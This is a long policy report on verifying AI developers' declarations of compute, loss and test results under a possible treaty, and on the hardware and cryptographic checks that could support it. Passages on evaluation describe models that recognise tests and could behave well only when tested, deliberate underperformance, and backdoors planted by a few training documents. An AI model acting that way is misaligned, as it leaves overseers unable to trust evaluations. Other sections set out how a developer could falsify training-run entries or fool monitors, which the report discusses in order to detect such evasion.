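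Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months on the faster trend and about a year and a half on the slower one. Declaring compute alongside loss would help to show which explanation is right, and Raschka would like to see a version of OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Even if a government knew when loss would reach that level, it wouldn't know which abilities to prepare for. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observing that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

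### Why losses on different texts can't be compared

Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than a novel, so the same model will have a lower loss on the code. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own codebase, which other companies don't have. Anthropic presumably used different text for the curve it published in December, so comparing that curve with OpenAI's wouldn't show which company is ahead.

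Loss is also an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, and for each the negative logarithms add up to 400. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200, their losses are 1.6 and 2.0. Dividing 400 by the number of characters instead gives 0.4 for both. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

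Training data can also distort the comparison, since a model that has read more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They decided that comparing loss on a fixed text would be unfair, so they used ten fairly easy tests instead, which gave noisier results. At 10^19 FLOP, they found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7 times for better models. If large companies improve their data at anything close to that rate, successive models will seldom have trained on similar enough text for a clean comparison.

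In practice, the distortion may be modest. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured 19 models with downloadable weights on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for their tokenizers. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the study's main result. A verifier could use the same approach by waiting until the developer had fixed the weights, then picking new text and having every developer's base model predict it. Nobody could have trained on that text, and the sample could be large, whereas OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

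### What loss leaves out

Even a fair comparison of losses would only cover the model before post-training. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

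A limit based on loss could therefore block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives figures that Anthropic published. OpenAI's o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and a capability score of 149, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule forbidding any model with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

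Ivanov estimated how much a cap on loss would slow progress. Among the 19 models, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year at the same loss, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. By this estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, though anywhere from 35% to 75% of the original speed could plausibly remain. Ivanov doubts that the estimate fully applies to the leading companies, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training.

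That shift is one of Anthropic's objections too. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that limiting pre-training would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

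A developer could also make a model's loss look worse than its capabilities warrant. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite however capable it is. A verifier would notice anything that crude, but a subtler version might work. Loss is still worth declaring because it is easy to measure and gives early warning of a stronger base model, but it shouldn't be the only figure that triggers a rule.

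### What a test score needs to say

Once training is over, the developer can test the model for the abilities that a rule covers. The result depends heavily on the test method, and a developer can honestly report very different results for the same model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success is 10% with one attempt, 41% (1 − 0.9^5) with five, and over 99% with 50.

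The tools a model can use during a test matter just as much. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. One explanation Epoch AI suggests is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A government that saw only that test's results might have missed the acceleration.

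To repeat a test, a verifier would need at least the following details.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a hash of the weights | Developers often change a model between outside testing and release |
| Safeguards switched on or off | A model that refuses a request may still be capable of carrying it out |
| Version of the test | The test's owner may correct or replace questions |
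| Instructions and tools | Web access or the ability to run code can change the score |
| Attempts per task, and how they count | The best of five is a different measure from the average of five |
| Time, tokens or money allowed per attempt | Reasoning models tend to do better with more |
| Effort to improve the score, such as fine-tuning | A quick test may miss abilities that a determined user would find |
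| Number of tasks | With 100 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of about 10 points either way |

The developer should also declare every run of the test. Otherwise, it could run the test ten times and report only the lowest score, even if it described the conditions accurately.

A model can affect its test results if it recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026, METR published a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well only when its behaviour is being tested. The study doesn't establish that models do so, and telling two kinds of test apart is easier than telling a test from real work. But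 the finding makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

A test also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they all score close to 100%, and Lorica writes that many benchmarks have become obsolete. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update their method every six months for this reason, and would have a group of experts from several fields choose the tests. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

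Most of these weaknesses, including poor tools, few attempts and deliberate underperformance, make a model look less capable than it is. A high score on a dangerous task is therefore strong evidence that the model can do the task, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Regulators can reasonably impose duties because of a high score, but should be slow to exempt a model because of a low one.

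### Checking that the result is genuine

A developer that wants to avoid a rule could test a weaker model and report the result under a stronger one's name. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that self-reported results provide very little confidence on their own. They say a verifier needs the tested model to be the right one, both sides to be able to protect their secrets, and the test to measure what it is supposed to.

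Hashes can show whether a company has substituted different weights for testing or deployment. The verifier repeats the last part of the declared training run to obtain the final weights and calculates their hash. It also hashes the weights used in the test and those the company later deploys. If all three hashes match, the weights are the same. The hash should also cover the code that runs the model, because different code could make the same weights perform worse.

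Developers often adjust a model after outsiders have tested it, and after even a slight change the hashes will no longer match. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of every change, so that a verifier could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But the size of a change is an imperfect guide to its effect, since a little extra training can greatly improve a particular skill. It would be safer to repeat the most important tests after any change that isn't trivial.

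The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the verifier doesn't want to reveal its test questions, since the developer could train the model to fail them. Confidential computing, which keeps data secret even while a chip is using it, could protect both. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that in one to four years it could prove that the model in use was the same one that was trained and tested. They were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough against a hostile state.

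Lower-tech methods could start sooner. For example, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during the tests, at some risk to the company's secrets. Anthropic plans something similar without a treaty. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to embed evaluators from several organisations to check its safety practices and the figures it reports. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

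A verifier could also repeat part of the test. Suppose the developer declares that its model solved 40% of 1,000 hacking tasks, and the verifier reruns 100 of them, chosen at random. If the declaration is true, the model should solve between about 30 and 50. A model that could solve 60% would have less than a 3% chance of solving 50 or fewer. The verifier can do this through the ordinary customer interface if the model is on public sale. If the developer uses the model only internally, the verifier needs access to the building or to a data centre that both sides trust.

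None of this guarantees that anyone tried hard enough to find what the model can do. The verifier might confirm the right weights and reproduce the score exactly, but with the same inadequate tools the developer used. Good testers may need to fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings, which takes much more access than asking it questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model is not underperforming on purpose. They suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that far more capable models are being used in the economy or the armed forces. Two of the most worrying uses, hacking and AI research, would be hard to detect that way.

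### What results give away

Test results can help competitors even when nobody publishes the method behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

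That arrangement shows that an assessor can publish a conclusion while keeping the evidence confidential. But the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Rival governments would probably not accept one another's assessors on those terms.

A detailed report on a dangerous ability is even more sensitive. It could reveal which systems the model broke into and which instructions worked best, and it would show a thief which model was worth stealing. Even a bare statement that a model has passed a threshold for weapons-related skills shows other developers that the threshold can be reached. The verifier can usually act without the transcripts if it knows the name of the test, its conditions and whether the model passed the threshold.

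Requiring developers to declare results could also discourage them from looking for dangerous abilities. If finding one delays a release by three months, a company that doesn't look can release sooner, and its declaration will still be accurate. California's rule on internal risk assessments has this weakness, because it covers only those a company chooses to make. A treaty could avoid the problem by specifying in advance which tests a developer must run and the minimum effort it must put into them. It could also let the verifier's own testers try the model, and penalise the developer much more heavily if they find a dangerous ability that it should have found and declared.

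## Can a false declaration be caught by comparing its entries?

A training run's compute, duration, chips and data depend on one another, so a developer that falsifies one entry may have to falsify others to match. Belfield proposes using this as a check. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its compute and data, so the declared duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. A regulator can have more confidence in each entry if all four are consistent, and has a reason to ask questions if they aren't.

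Erben and colleagues apply the same idea to the compute total. They argue that under-reporting the total gets harder as the regulator compares more methods of estimating it. That holds only if the methods use different facts, and they don't when the developer calculates its utilisation from the model and data.

### Testing the imaginary run

For the imaginary run, the hardware formula and the formula based on the model and data both give 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a rule applies above 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier knows only the chips and the dates. At full utilisation, 50,000 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 35 days, so the verifier can't tell from these entries whether the run stayed below the threshold. Crossing it would require 66% utilisation, only a little above the usual range.

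Suppose the developer declared 50 trillion tokens but trained on 100 trillion, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Doing that in 35 days with 16-bit numbers would require an implausible 80% utilisation, so a verifier might rule out the larger dataset. But many chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would reduce the required utilisation to 40%. The developer can therefore train with 8-bit numbers, declare 16-bit, and report the chips, dates and utilisation truthfully. Each false entry halves the result of one formula, so both give 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

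The check therefore needs every quantity in the two formulas. The table shows what the verifier loses if one of them is missing, assuming that the rest are true and that utilisation is 40% unless stated otherwise.

| Missing entry | What the hardware would allow |
|---|---|
| Number or type of chips | A run of any size |
| Dates | Up to 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips ran for a year |
| Number format | 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 1.2 × 10^26 with 8-bit |
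| Utilisation | 3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, at the usual 20% to 60% |
| Active parameters or tokens | 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with no second total to compare it with |

Expected capability is easier to leave out of the declaration, because comparing it with the declared compute would expose only large lies. If prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, as in the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, doubling the compute reduces the error by only about 10%, which differences in data and training methods could easily hide. Understating compute by a factor of a hundred would show up, because that much extra compute halves the error. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating compute from test scores as a spot check on models that developers declare as clearly below the threshold. A surprisingly good score could also come from a better algorithm or a good teacher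 model, so it would justify asking the developer for an explanation but not accusing them of a false declaration.

### Why false entries can agree

A developer can choose the total it wants to declare and work backwards to entries that produce it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the developer's own figures can't detect this kind of fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. At least one entry therefore has to rest on evidence the developer doesn't control.

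The checked entry also has to be a false one. Counting the chips would not expose the lie about 100 trillion tokens, because the developer declared the true number of chips. Counting them would help if the developer had used 100,000 chips and declared only 50,000.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example that is harder to catch. A developer with its own data centre says it uses 80% of its computing power for inference and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model. If the site has 250,000 chips, the developer could declare a fictitious run on 50,000 of them while secretly performing 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Satellite images, electricity bills and a count of the chips would all match its declaration. A cloud company might notice which machines were exchanging data, but here the developer owns the machines. The developer could also divide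 one long run into several supposedly unrelated ones, each with entries that agree with one another.

An owner with mixed hardware can also hide work by misreporting which server did which job. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner claims that each server did the job it is worse at, for a total of 100 units of each job. In fact, each server did the job it is better at, for a total of 200 units of each, so half the work is undeclared. Baker and colleagues would require owners to account for their chips as if they had assigned the work efficiently.

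When the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill is an independent record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total compute to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year, after checking the sum of the customer's jobs against the chip-hours billed. The bill for the imaginary run would show 42 million chip-hours. If the developer declared 30 days instead of 35, its entries would account for only 36 million.

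Customers could avoid a check against cloud records by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so the proposal would have the companies share information. The cloud bill also doesn't show which number format was used, since 42 million chip-hours cost the same either way. Erben and colleagues note that these records normally give only an upper limit on the size of a run. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it difficult for the EU to demand the records. Developers could instead ask their cloud companies to supply them voluntarily.

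Collecting entries at different times also makes it harder to invent a consistent set. A developer that forecasts 50 trillion tokens before the run, then decides halfway through to use 100 trillion, has to make its final account match a forecast it can no longer change. Collecting entries this way does little against a developer that planned the lie from the start.

### Which entries outsiders can check

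Baker and colleagues compare the resources used in AI by their physical size and by how many other uses they have. AI chips take up a lot of space and have fairly specialised uses, which makes them relatively easy to account for. Electricity also requires large equipment but has many more uses. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space. The table extends this comparison to the entries in a declaration, starting with those that are easiest to check against outside evidence.

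| Entry | Evidence from outside the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power capacity | Satellite images, permits, electricity suppliers | Shows what the site could do, not what it did |
| Type and number of chips | Sales records, inspectors' counts | Smuggled chips may be missing from the records |
| Dates | Hourly meter readings, cloud bills | The chips may have been doing other work |
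| Capability | Tests by anyone with access to the model | Says little about compute; impossible before there is a model |
| Utilisation and number format | Sensors on the chips | Needs equipment inside the data centre |
| Active parameters | Speed and price of the model's answers | Both also depend on the hardware and the company's pricing |
| Amount of data | Very little | Needs stored training records or special hardware |

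Unfortunately, the lie about 100 trillion tokens involves two entries near the bottom. If an inspector established that the run used 8-bit numbers, the developer could correct that entry and lower its declared utilisation to 20%, which would bring the total back to 6 × 10^25. The verifier would also need its own evidence of utilisation, or a direct measurement of how many operations the chips performed.

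*flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an attempt at such a measurement. Its author estimated the FLOP in small training jobs from the chips' power draw, memory bandwidth use and the traffic between them. The median error was 10.4% on jobs not used to calibrate the method. The author then designed jobs to fool it, which raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low.

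An error that large matters for the imaginary run, because if a reading of 6 × 10^25 FLOP were 41% too low, the true total would be 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the developer had performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the reading could be as low as 7.1 × 10^25, only 18% more than the declared figure.

The developer also has some control over measurements taken inside its own building. Secret training during the initial recording could stop Kimpson's power monitor from detecting hidden training later, and an honest mistake also made the monitor fail. When Kimpson used recordings of an idle chip to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the model of permitted work, the monitor missed all 188 bursts of hidden training. Testing the monitor on a known example of training would have exposed this fault, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the example instead of 100%.

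Checking the amount of data may require new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor with each AI chip. The processor would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, and could count the data in much the same way. A verifier could trace the receipts from the random starting weights to the finished model and add them up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests also logging the amount and hash of everything that enters the cluster, because a developer might try to hide earlier work by bringing in its results as ordinary data.

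Employees could provide this evidence without any new technology. Baker and colleagues point out that someone who knows of no violation may still know something that contradicts the declaration. For example, an engineer might casually mention that the run used 8-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues suggest regularly sending a range of staff to an office that the verifier controls, so that the employer can't tell who has reported something. How well this works depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are to the employer.

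### How large a mismatch should count?

Entries in an honest declaration often disagree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they recalculated results to save memory. The European Commission (2025) lets developers leave this recomputation out of their totals, so a developer could follow European rules and still fail a comparison with the chips' activity. The verifier can still test this explanation, because repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the usual total and would not explain a gap of 50%.

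Honest mistakes can also produce larger gaps between entries than lies. Confusing total with active parameters can cause an eightfold error, while the lie about the imaginary run involves only a factor of two.

Proposed tolerances vary widely, partly because they have different purposes. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The European Commission allows an overall error of 30%. Erben and colleagues would treat two totals that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

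The 30% margin allows two estimates of the same total to differ by a factor of at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or nearly 1.9, which happens when the true value is at the top of one estimate's margin and the bottom of the other's. That is close to the twofold difference that researchers have found between honest estimates. A tenfold limit is much too loose for deciding when to ask questions, because a developer could declare 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 5 × 10^26 and stay within it, even if the other entries revealed the true size.

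A narrow limit would produce many false alarms. Suppose a verifier receives 50 declarations a year, two of them false, and its limit flags half of the false ones and 20% of the honest ones. It would flag about 11 declarations, only one of them false. That many false alarms is acceptable if a flagged developer only has to answer a letter, but not if it has to shut down a data centre.

A verifier can therefore ask questions about a much smaller gap than would justify an accusation. How small a gap should prompt questions also depends on how close the run is to a threshold. If one method gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 4 × 10^24, both are far below a threshold of 10^26 and the difference hardly matters. If the totals are 6 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, the verifier needs an explanation, even though the gap is within the range of honest error.

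Some entries also deserve more trust than others. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group estimates compute, model size and dataset size when developers don't report them, and it includes a rating of the group's confidence in each estimate. A verifier could rate the entries in a declaration the same way, giving more weight to a chip count by inspectors than to a token count that only the developer has seen.

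Developers that know the limit could under-report by slightly less than that. The verifier can look for this by comparing several declarations from the same company. Random errors should go in both directions, so if ten independent comparisons all suggested under-reporting, the odds against this happening by chance would be about 1,000 to one. But recomputation always pushes the difference in the same direction, so the verifier would have to correct for that effect first.

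### What to do when entries disagree

The verifier should first ask the developer to explain the mismatch. Erben and colleagues would have the regulator request a fuller justification of each total, including the figures used in the formulas. Asking how the developer counted could resolve many honest mismatches within days.

Asking about a mismatch can also help a dishonest developer, because it shows which entries don't fit. If the verifier asks why the two totals differ by a factor of two, the developer may falsely claim to have entered the wrong number format. It is safer to obtain cloud bills and meter readings before asking, and to request the original job settings and logs rather than a corrected summary.

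Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thinks they were not as simple as the title suggests. The European Commission had promised a collaborative, staged approach, but it can later evaluate a model itself, order its recall or impose fines.

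Rival states would need somewhere to discuss such questions, and Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts. Studies of arms control have found such commissions useful for settling misunderstandings. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the verifier could inspect more chips or interview more staff at the site in question. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility repeat its inventory, which is slow and expensive. The expense of these follow-up checks gives honest developers a reason to fill in their declarations carefully.

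After that, the verifier could ask to see more of the developer's confidential information or, in an extreme case, demand that the developer switch off some clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for violations that remain ambiguous. Without them, a state could commit repeated small violations, each with a plausible excuse. But penalties without proof will sometimes fall on an honest state, and a government that expects this may refuse to join the treaty.

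## Can sensitive entries be proved without being shown?

The evidence that would settle a dispute about a training run is mostly in the data, the code and the weights, which developers least want to hand over. Researchers have proposed several ways for a verifier to check these without seeing them. The methods that are easy to run prove little, and the stronger ones are either unfinished or very slow.

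### Hashing an entry now and opening it later

A developer can give the verifier a hash of a file and keep the file itself. If a question comes up a year later, the developer produces the file and the verifier checks that it gives the same hash.

Short entries need extra protection, because a verifier who has the hash of the active parameter count could hash every plausible count until one matched. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random string to the number before hashing it, and reveals both later. For a large collection, the developer can hash every file, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. It lets the developer prove that one file out of a million belonged to the declared collection by supplying that file and 20 hashes, without showing the other files.

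A match shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that the developer used it in the run. The developer could also claim to have lost the file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for checking rival states, treats a lost file as a failed test.

The timing of the hash matters too. Shavit suggests having the chips record a hash of the settings and training data when the run starts. The developer can't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't invent a false record that leads to them. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the training data includes the model's own attempts, which don't exist when the run starts.

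### Repeating parts of the run

Shavit's main proposal connects the hashes to what the chips did. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip freezes the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and calculates a hash. The developer stores the copy. The chip keeps the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, with the settings, data and checkpoints, and gives the verifier only hashes of these.
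3. Inspectors read the saved hashes from a random sample of chips. For each one, the developer has to identify the transcript that explains it.
4. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the earlier one, it repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one.
5. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check the rule, for example by counting the operations or searching the data.

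The random timing prevents the developer from loading fake weights just before a snapshot. Each chip holds only a slice of the model, but that slice contains millions of numbers or more, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same slice. A developer could still claim that a slice was just the random starting weights, or present one long run as several short ones. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator can reproduce.

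*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that rerunning parts of a training run can verify practically all of its properties, including the architecture, settings and data. It estimates that chips will be able to log the model weights they hold within one to five years.

For the imaginary run, repeating 1% of the training would take 420,000 chip-hours and cost $840,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A checking cluster of 1,000 chips would need about two and a half weeks.

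Storage limits how thorough the check can be. A checkpoint must include the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, so a typical one takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.4 terabytes for this model. Saving 800 of them would take 1.9 petabytes and cost about $38,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. They would divide the run into 800 segments, so repeating 1% of the run would mean checking eight. If 5% of the segments were false, the verifier would have a 34% chance of finding at least one. With 8,000 checkpoints, it could check 80 shorter segments with the same amount of computation, and its chance would rise to 98%. Storage would then cost $384,000 a month, which is small beside the $84 million that the run itself cost.

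More checkpoints don't help if the developer hid the forbidden data in a single segment. Repeating 1% of the run then has only a 1% chance of finding it, however short the segments are.

The snapshots also slow training. At Shavit's rate of one per chip every ten days, 50,000 chips would produce 5,000 snapshots a day, or one every 17 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the whole run for a second, training would take about 6% longer.

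### Why the results don't match exactly

Even an honest developer usually can't reproduce its own weights exactly, because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips combine the partial results in different orders. The resulting small differences accumulate over many training steps.

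The verifier therefore has to accept a near match:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here W is the checkpoint the developer declared, W′ is the result of repeating the segment, and the bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance, ε, has to be large enough to allow for rounding differences in an honest run, so a dishonest developer could also make small changes without exceeding it.

Researchers developed this test, known as proof-of-learning, to show who had trained a model. Others then found ways to make false transcripts that passed it. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the methods were still rules of thumb without proof of security. A treaty would make the problem harder, because a cheater would know the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on the fake than on the original run. The tests that Choi and colleagues published in 2023, including the memorisation test, together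 caught every type of fake transcript then described in the literature.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists proof of training among the methods that need more research. Small additions to the data remain the main weakness. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger), and that statistical tests could miss those documents.

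The developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run, which gives the verifier one advantage. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### Making the results match

Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that every step gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware, which removes the need for a tolerance. Their software fixes the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the random numbers. They published the data, the code and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the hash. If even one document is missing from the declared data, the hash for the step that used it won't match.

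On 48 H100 chips, standard training software processed 1.14 million tokens a second, while the reproducible version processed 217,000, or 169,000 when it also hashed every step. A fivefold slowdown would raise the cost of the imaginary run from $84 million to $420 million. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead, especially for hashing. Their model is completely public, so they have shown how to repeat a run exactly but not how to do it in secret.

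*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes letting the chips add numbers in whatever order is fastest and recording what a second machine needs to imitate them. The record would include the chip model, the software versions, how the developer divided the work among chips and how many inputs they processed at once. The author has demonstrated this for a finished 4-billion-parameter model answering questions, but not for training.

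*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with lower overhead. At every training step, it adds a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights to a signed log. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The system reliably detected added data, unlike the tests by Choi and colleagues.

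However, the signing program runs on the developer's own computer. The practical version assumes that the developer can't copy or alter the program, whose code Liu and Sharma deliberately made hard to read. This protection may be enough for the public leaderboard they built it for, where researchers want to show that their results are genuine, but a government's hackers could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

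### Checking inside the developer's chips

All of these methods except the public replay need somewhere to examine the transcript without leaking it. One option is confidential computing on the developer's own chips. The developer and the verifier encrypt their files so that only a program they have both approved can open them, and only on a particular chip. The chip runs the program, keeps the files hidden while it works, and signs the result.

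Baker and colleagues describe how chips could use this to certify an entire training run. Each chip would sign a statement that it had produced certain weights from certain code and data. The chip would also have to be unable to skip or delete a statement, because otherwise the developer could certify only its permitted work. A limited version is already available as open-source software. A full version would have to recognise the weights and data in a chip's memory even if the developer had disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

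Confidential computing is already on sale and can run with little slowdown, at least when people use a finished model. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it made H100 chips 4% to 8% slower. On Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% with careful settings and 30% to 40% with standard ones. Part of the slowdown depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging encrypted data, so large training runs could be affected more.

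The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those parties were cooperating, and protecting secrets from a hostile government is much harder. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. The verifier also has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that the gap between commercial products and what a treaty would need is still substantial, but narrowing.

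### Checking in a room that both sides guard

The developer could instead take its transcript to a small separate cluster with no outside connection. The verifier's software would check the files against the hashes, repeat some segments of the training run and run the agreed tests. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster.

Baker and colleagues split control of the cluster between the verifier and the developer. The verifier supplies and guards the chips so that it can be sure the results are real. The developer controls everything that leaves, to protect its secrets. For example, the developer could line the room with metal to block radio signals, watch the operators and search them for storage devices on the way out.

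The verifier still has to repeat the developer's work, which ran on chips the verifier may not trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating those chips in software would be about 10,000 times slower. The developer could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips, but then the rounding would differ.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to use fast chips that nobody trusts. The verifier's own simple computer gives such a chip the task but withholds the answer that the developer declared. A rigged chip has no answer to copy, so it can pass reliably only by doing the calculation. The developer, the verifier and a third party would each run their own equipment on the same files, and no result would leave the room unless all three agreed. Glass-fibre splitters would copy the incoming data to each party. Both sides can inspect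 a splitter because it is fused glass with no electronics.

This avoids having to build a computer that rival states both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to do that for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The goal stated in the draft is to install the whole system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. For 50,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $15 million.

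Those figures are targets for a system that nobody has built. The design also suits running finished models better than training them. Like the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), it relies mainly on network taps that hash the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Chips that serve customers can work in groups of a few hundred, but a training run may connect the whole cluster. The taps would then have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much heavier traffic inside it.

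### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a guarded room. The developer proves mathematically that it carried out a certain calculation, and the verifier learns the result but not the private numbers used in it.

The developer first commits to the weights, much as it would with a hash, and rewrites the calculation as equations in whole numbers. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums. In each round of checking a sum, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that started with a false total would have to keep its replies consistent with random numbers it couldn't predict, so it would almost certainly fail. Random masking keeps the replies from revealing the weights.

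Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. In the comparison of published systems in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the largest models with proofs of training steps have 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only fine-tuning that changes a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one of these fine-tuning steps takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step for a similar method.

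If proving the whole imaginary run took 1,000 times the usual computation, it would use 42 billion chip-hours and cost $84 billion. The same 50,000 chips would take 96 years to finish.

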